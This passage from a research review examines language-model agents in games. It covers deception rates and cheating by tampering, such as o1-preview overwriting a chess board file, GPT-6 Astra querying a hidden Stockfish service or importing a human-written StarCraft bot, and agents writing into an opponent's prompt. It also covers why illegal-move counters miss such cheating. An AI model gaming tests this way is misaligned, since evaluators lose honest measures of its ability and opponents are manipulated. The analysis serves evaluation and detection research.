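| D | 80 | 10 | 40% | 40% |

Within each model, deception is equally common in turns with and without an illegal move, so there is no direct link between the two. Across the four models, however, the rates of deception and illegal moves have an almost perfect negative correlation (r = −0.998).

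Pooling the turns from all the models can give the same false impression, that illegal moves are a sign of honesty. Of the 250 turns with an illegal move, 44 (18%) are deceptive, compared with 956 (25%) of the 3,750 other turns.

The comparison across models can also hide a real effect. Suppose a prompt to play aggressively adds two percentage points to every model's illegal-move rate and five to its deception rate. Both rates rise in every model, but the correlation across the four is still −0.998, because raising a rate by the same amount in every model doesn't change the differences between models.

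Other shared causes can shift the correlation in the opposite direction. In PieArena, for example, the moderate positive link between lying and invalid output depended on four models from one developer. Adjusting for a reasoning score would help, but a single score is a rough measure of capability, and studies rarely test enough models to adjust for training and developer as well.

Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this problem. Researchers change one feature of the game or the prompt and count both behaviours, while the model's training and basic ability stay the same. The effects can be very large. Claude Opus 5's rate of deceptive games fell by 82 percentage points when the other players learned that someone was informed, and GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its promises in one game and 15% in another. A study that reports a single deception rate for each model ignores this variation.

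Comparisons within one model still require a fixed reasoning budget, because more time to reason can make the model more capable. The positions should also be equally difficult in both conditions. An intervention on honesty can affect competence too. When Casey and colleagues replayed a recorded game without their usual limit on private notes, the strongest honesty setting made Qwen3.6-27B repeat the same four sentences in a loop. The replies were still valid JSON, so counting malformed outputs would not have revealed the problem.

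## Cheating by tampering with the game

A strict rules engine removes most of the motive for breaking the rules, but only if the agent is limited to submitting moves and messages. An agent that can also run commands on the computer hosting the game can rewrite the stored position, weaken the opponent or get advice from another program, and then win with legal moves.

Rewriting the position and weakening the opponent are forms of tampering. Taking advice is better described as outside help because it leaves the game unchanged, but it defeats the purpose of testing the agent's own play. Studies of cheating usually count both tampering and outside help.

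### Palisade's chess experiments

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told language models to win a game of chess as Black against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. Fortune (2025) reports that the models entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs text commands. The shell also gave them access to the game's files. The models wrote their reasoning in a "scratchpad" before each move.

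According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing*, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in roughly one in ten. These rates count attempts whether or not the agent won, so they would include an agent that edited the wrong file, or that improved its position and then blundered.

*Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, reports that o1-preview cheated in several ways: it ran a second copy of Stockfish for advice, replaced the opposing engine and overwrote the board. The release version of o1 did not hack the game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when prompted to.

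o1-preview's scratchpad contains unusually direct evidence of intent. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes a losing position in which the model wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that stored the position, and its opponent resigned. The model had distinguished between winning and winning fairly, and it had a gain in mind. But it also reasoned that the task allowed unfair methods, so it may not have regarded them as forbidden.

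*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. Agents most often edited the stored board, for example to put themselves one move from victory or to give themselves an extra turn. They could then finish the game with a legal move.

### GPT-6 Astra and the chess engine

Dean Valentine published Goodhart Labs' newer version of the chess test in September 2026. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a post on an AI consultancy's website, describes the set-up. The agent plays White against Stockfish and scores only if it wins. The prompt describes the game as a test of the agent's chess ability but does not forbid using an engine. The agent can inspect files and run commands, which lets it find a local service that recommends moves. Asking that service to search for a move during the game counts as cheating.

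GPT-6 Astra did so in all ten games on the first build of the test and in eight of ten on an updated build.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *CheatBench*, with 20 games for each model and prompt. Astra again used the engine in 90% of games, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 30%. The team then changed one sentence of the prompt. The original sentence described a test of the agent's ability to beat the best current chess algorithms, while the new one referred to its "chess ability with other players". They kept the rest of the test the same, including the opponent.

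| Model | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Chance could not plausibly explain the drop for Astra. For Fable, a difference this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

The echohive post also reports a small pilot. Astra used the engine in three of ten games with the original task. It used the engine in none of ten games when the prompt began with a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention chess engines. All ten agents given the agreement played to the end and lost.

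This is weak evidence that the agreement works. If it made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 20% of the time. The games with and without the agreement also ran in separate batches, one batch after the other, so something else may have changed between them. Even if the agreement helps, no cheating in ten games is compatible with a true cheating rate of about 25%.

The pilot's baseline may be more informative. Astra cheated in 30% of the pilot's baseline games and 90% of Valentine's, a difference too large to be chance. The task was the same, but the harness and reasoning settings differed. Cheating rates, like illegal-move rates, therefore depend partly on the software around the model.

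### Was "win" the whole instruction?

A natural objection is that these models were told to win, and nobody had ruled out using the files or the engine. BGR's *ChatGPT o1 Hacked A Chess Game To Cheat Against A Better Opponent* makes this point about an earlier Palisade trial, in which o1 altered a game file in all five runs without being told to. Palisade thought its prompt did not push the model very hard towards hacking.

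Most of Astra's engine use disappeared when Phan and colleagues changed the sentence, which supports much of the objection. They argue that the original wording sets an obviously impossible task, since no agent can beat a top engine by its own play, and so leaves the agent unsure what it is supposed to do.

But both versions of the prompt begin by telling the agent that the test measures its ability to play chess. A person who copied an engine's moves in such a test could hardly claim not to have known its purpose. Phan and colleagues make a similar argument about job interviews, where candidates understand that the work should be their own even if the interviewer doesn't list every forbidden action. Even under the clearer wording, Astra used the engine in three of 20 games.

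Their own benchmark avoids the impossible task by having the agent play chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, which gives it a good chance of winning honestly. A configuration file reveals the address of an engine, and calling the engine counts as cheating. Of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in these games, while Grok 4.7 always did. The table shows how four of the models behaved when the prompt also contained a reminder.

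| Model | No reminder (chess and Go) | Told to do its own work (chess) | Told "Don't cheat!" (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 73% | 87% |

The first column includes Go and the others don't, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the objection fits Astra much better than Gemini, because Astra stopped cheating at chess once the limit was explicit, while Gemini cheated in most games even when told directly not to.

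Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the instructions more systematically. They planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the game's code, and used a program to record every use. In three single-player games, five models cheated less when prompted to follow the rules, and even less when forbidden to hack, but the rate never reached zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.

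Most models cheated more when the games were harder, with fewer guesses in Wordle or longer puzzles. We would expect this if the models were weighing cheating against honest play, since a harder game lowers the value of playing honestly.

The goal a model is given can also change its method. In *Winning at All Cost*, models told not to lose often quit the game, which satisfies the instruction literally without any tampering.

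### A borrowed StarCraft bot

An incident in October 2026 took place in StarSkirmish, a public contest rather than a planned test of cheating. Language models in the contest have an hour to write a bot, a program that plays the war game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The bots then play each other and bots written by people.

On October 2, GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-made bot. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Astra downloaded another human-made bot, Stardust, and tried to use it in place of its own. Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote Stardust in 2020, and according to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026), one StarCraft ranking rates it the best bot by a human author. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. His later posts, quoted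 in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), indicate that Astra went on to lose 1,000 games without a win.

Kicevski points out that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one, but leaves open whether importing one counts as cheating. Programmers routinely reuse other people's code, and a model trained to write software may treat a contest entry like any other programming job. The case for calling it cheating is that Astra tried to replace its whole entry with somebody else's in a contest meant to compare what the models could write.

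The headlines attribute frustration to Astra, but the reports by Kicevski, Europa Press and Slashdot quote none of its reasoning. The download was clearly deliberate, but it is much less clear whether the model recognised it as against the rules. One incident also cannot show how often this happens.

### Would an illegal-move counter catch it?

The table compares these cases with ordinary illegal moves.

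| | Ordinary illegal move | Outside help | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The normal way of submitting moves | Another program or the internet | The game's files, opponent or scoring |
| Steps | One reply | Find the help, request it, submit the result | Find the right component, change it, continue playing |
| Rules engine's record | A rejected move | Legal moves | Usually legal moves, from a false position or against a weakened opponent |
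| Typical reasoning | Wrong rule, wrong position or no check | A plan to use the helper | A plan to change the game, with a gain in mind |
| Where evidence appears | The engine's error log | The command log, or a comparison with engine moves | The command log, file records or a full replay |

Counting illegal moves would miss nearly all of this cheating. Schneier on Security describes o1-preview as "in effect making illegal moves" when it altered the board, but the engine checks each move against the altered board, so it finds nothing to reject.

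The harness could detect an edited position by keeping its own record of the game, replaying every move from the start, and comparing the result with the current position. This would not detect a weakened opponent or an engine's advice, because every move in those games is legal.

Organisers of human chess also have to detect cheating. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes methods that compare a player's moves with an engine's choices or use statistical models of the mistakes people make. For language models, the command log is simpler and more reliable evidence. Valentine's test records requests to the engine instead of inferring them from the quality of play.

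Cheating with an engine can lower the illegal-move rate. Suppose ten agents each play a game of 50 moves. Seven play honestly and make one illegal move each, a rate of 2%. The other three copy their moves from an engine, and all of those moves are legal. A researcher who used illegal moves to detect cheating would flag the seven honest agents and clear the three that cheated.

In contests where agents write code, the usual error checks have a similar weakness. *LLM Skirmish* (2026), a separate contest with its own war game, validates each agent's script and returns any error message, and the agent gets up to three attempts to fix it. A check for faulty code would probably accept a well-written bot regardless of who wrote it.

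The number of steps also makes accident a weaker explanation. A model can make an illegal chess move by misreading one square, but to cheat with an engine it has to find the service, work out how to use it and query it repeatedly. In one of echohive's games, Astra made 63 searches and won. Ordinary errors can also recur. The small models in *Legal Is Not Good* kept trying to train units in occupied cities, but those attempts kept failing. In Roth and colleagues' runs of ten Wordle games, by contrast, models repeated an action that had worked. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again.

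A model can reason its way to the honest choice and then act otherwise, so its stated reasoning still has to be interpreted with care. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests outside games, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its ability. After seven designs were rejected, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file with its next command. This is better evidence that a model knowingly broke a rule than anything in the StarCraft reports, although the model gave no reason for opening the file.

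Training also seems to affect the two behaviours differently. Kolasani and colleagues found that reasoning models lost far fewer chess games to instruction-following failures than other models did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, substantially increased how often models exploited loopholes in their tasks. Phan and colleagues' comparison with older models suggests that one reason is a greater ability to find opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks outside games, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did. They also cheated less often after finding one, so this ability does not fully explain the difference.

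### When tampering also deceives

An agent can tamper with a game without deceiving anyone. One of echohive's agents announced that it had found a Stockfish service and would use it to check its moves. This broke the spirit of the test, but anyone who read the agent's messages would have known how it won. If the agent had presented the win as its own play, it would also have misled the people running the test.

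A cheating rate doesn't measure deception. In several of Phan and colleagues' categories, an agent that reads a forbidden file counts as cheating even if it later admits doing so. Measuring deception would also require comparing the agent's final account with its command log. Cases where the agent doesn't mention what it did are harder to classify. An agent that enters somebody else's bot in a contest for its own work implies that it wrote the bot, even if it makes no false statement, but it may have seen no need to mention the source.

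The victim can also be another player. In Roth and colleagues' two-player games, one planted file contained both players' instructions, and whatever an agent wrote in another file appeared in the opponent's prompt on every turn. Across 12 models, agents read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of runs of three games and wrote to the opponent's prompt in 3.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to the opponent's prompt in 31.4% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 5.7%.

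Reading the instructions gives an agent secret information without creating a false belief, but writing to the prompt can create one, for example if the agent inserts a false report about the game. The agent could also insert a command to play badly, similar to the orders disguised as an administrator's in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy test. Here, however, some agents used the planted file without being told to. Roth and colleagues count any text an agent inserts, so the 3.8% includes both kinds of manipulation.
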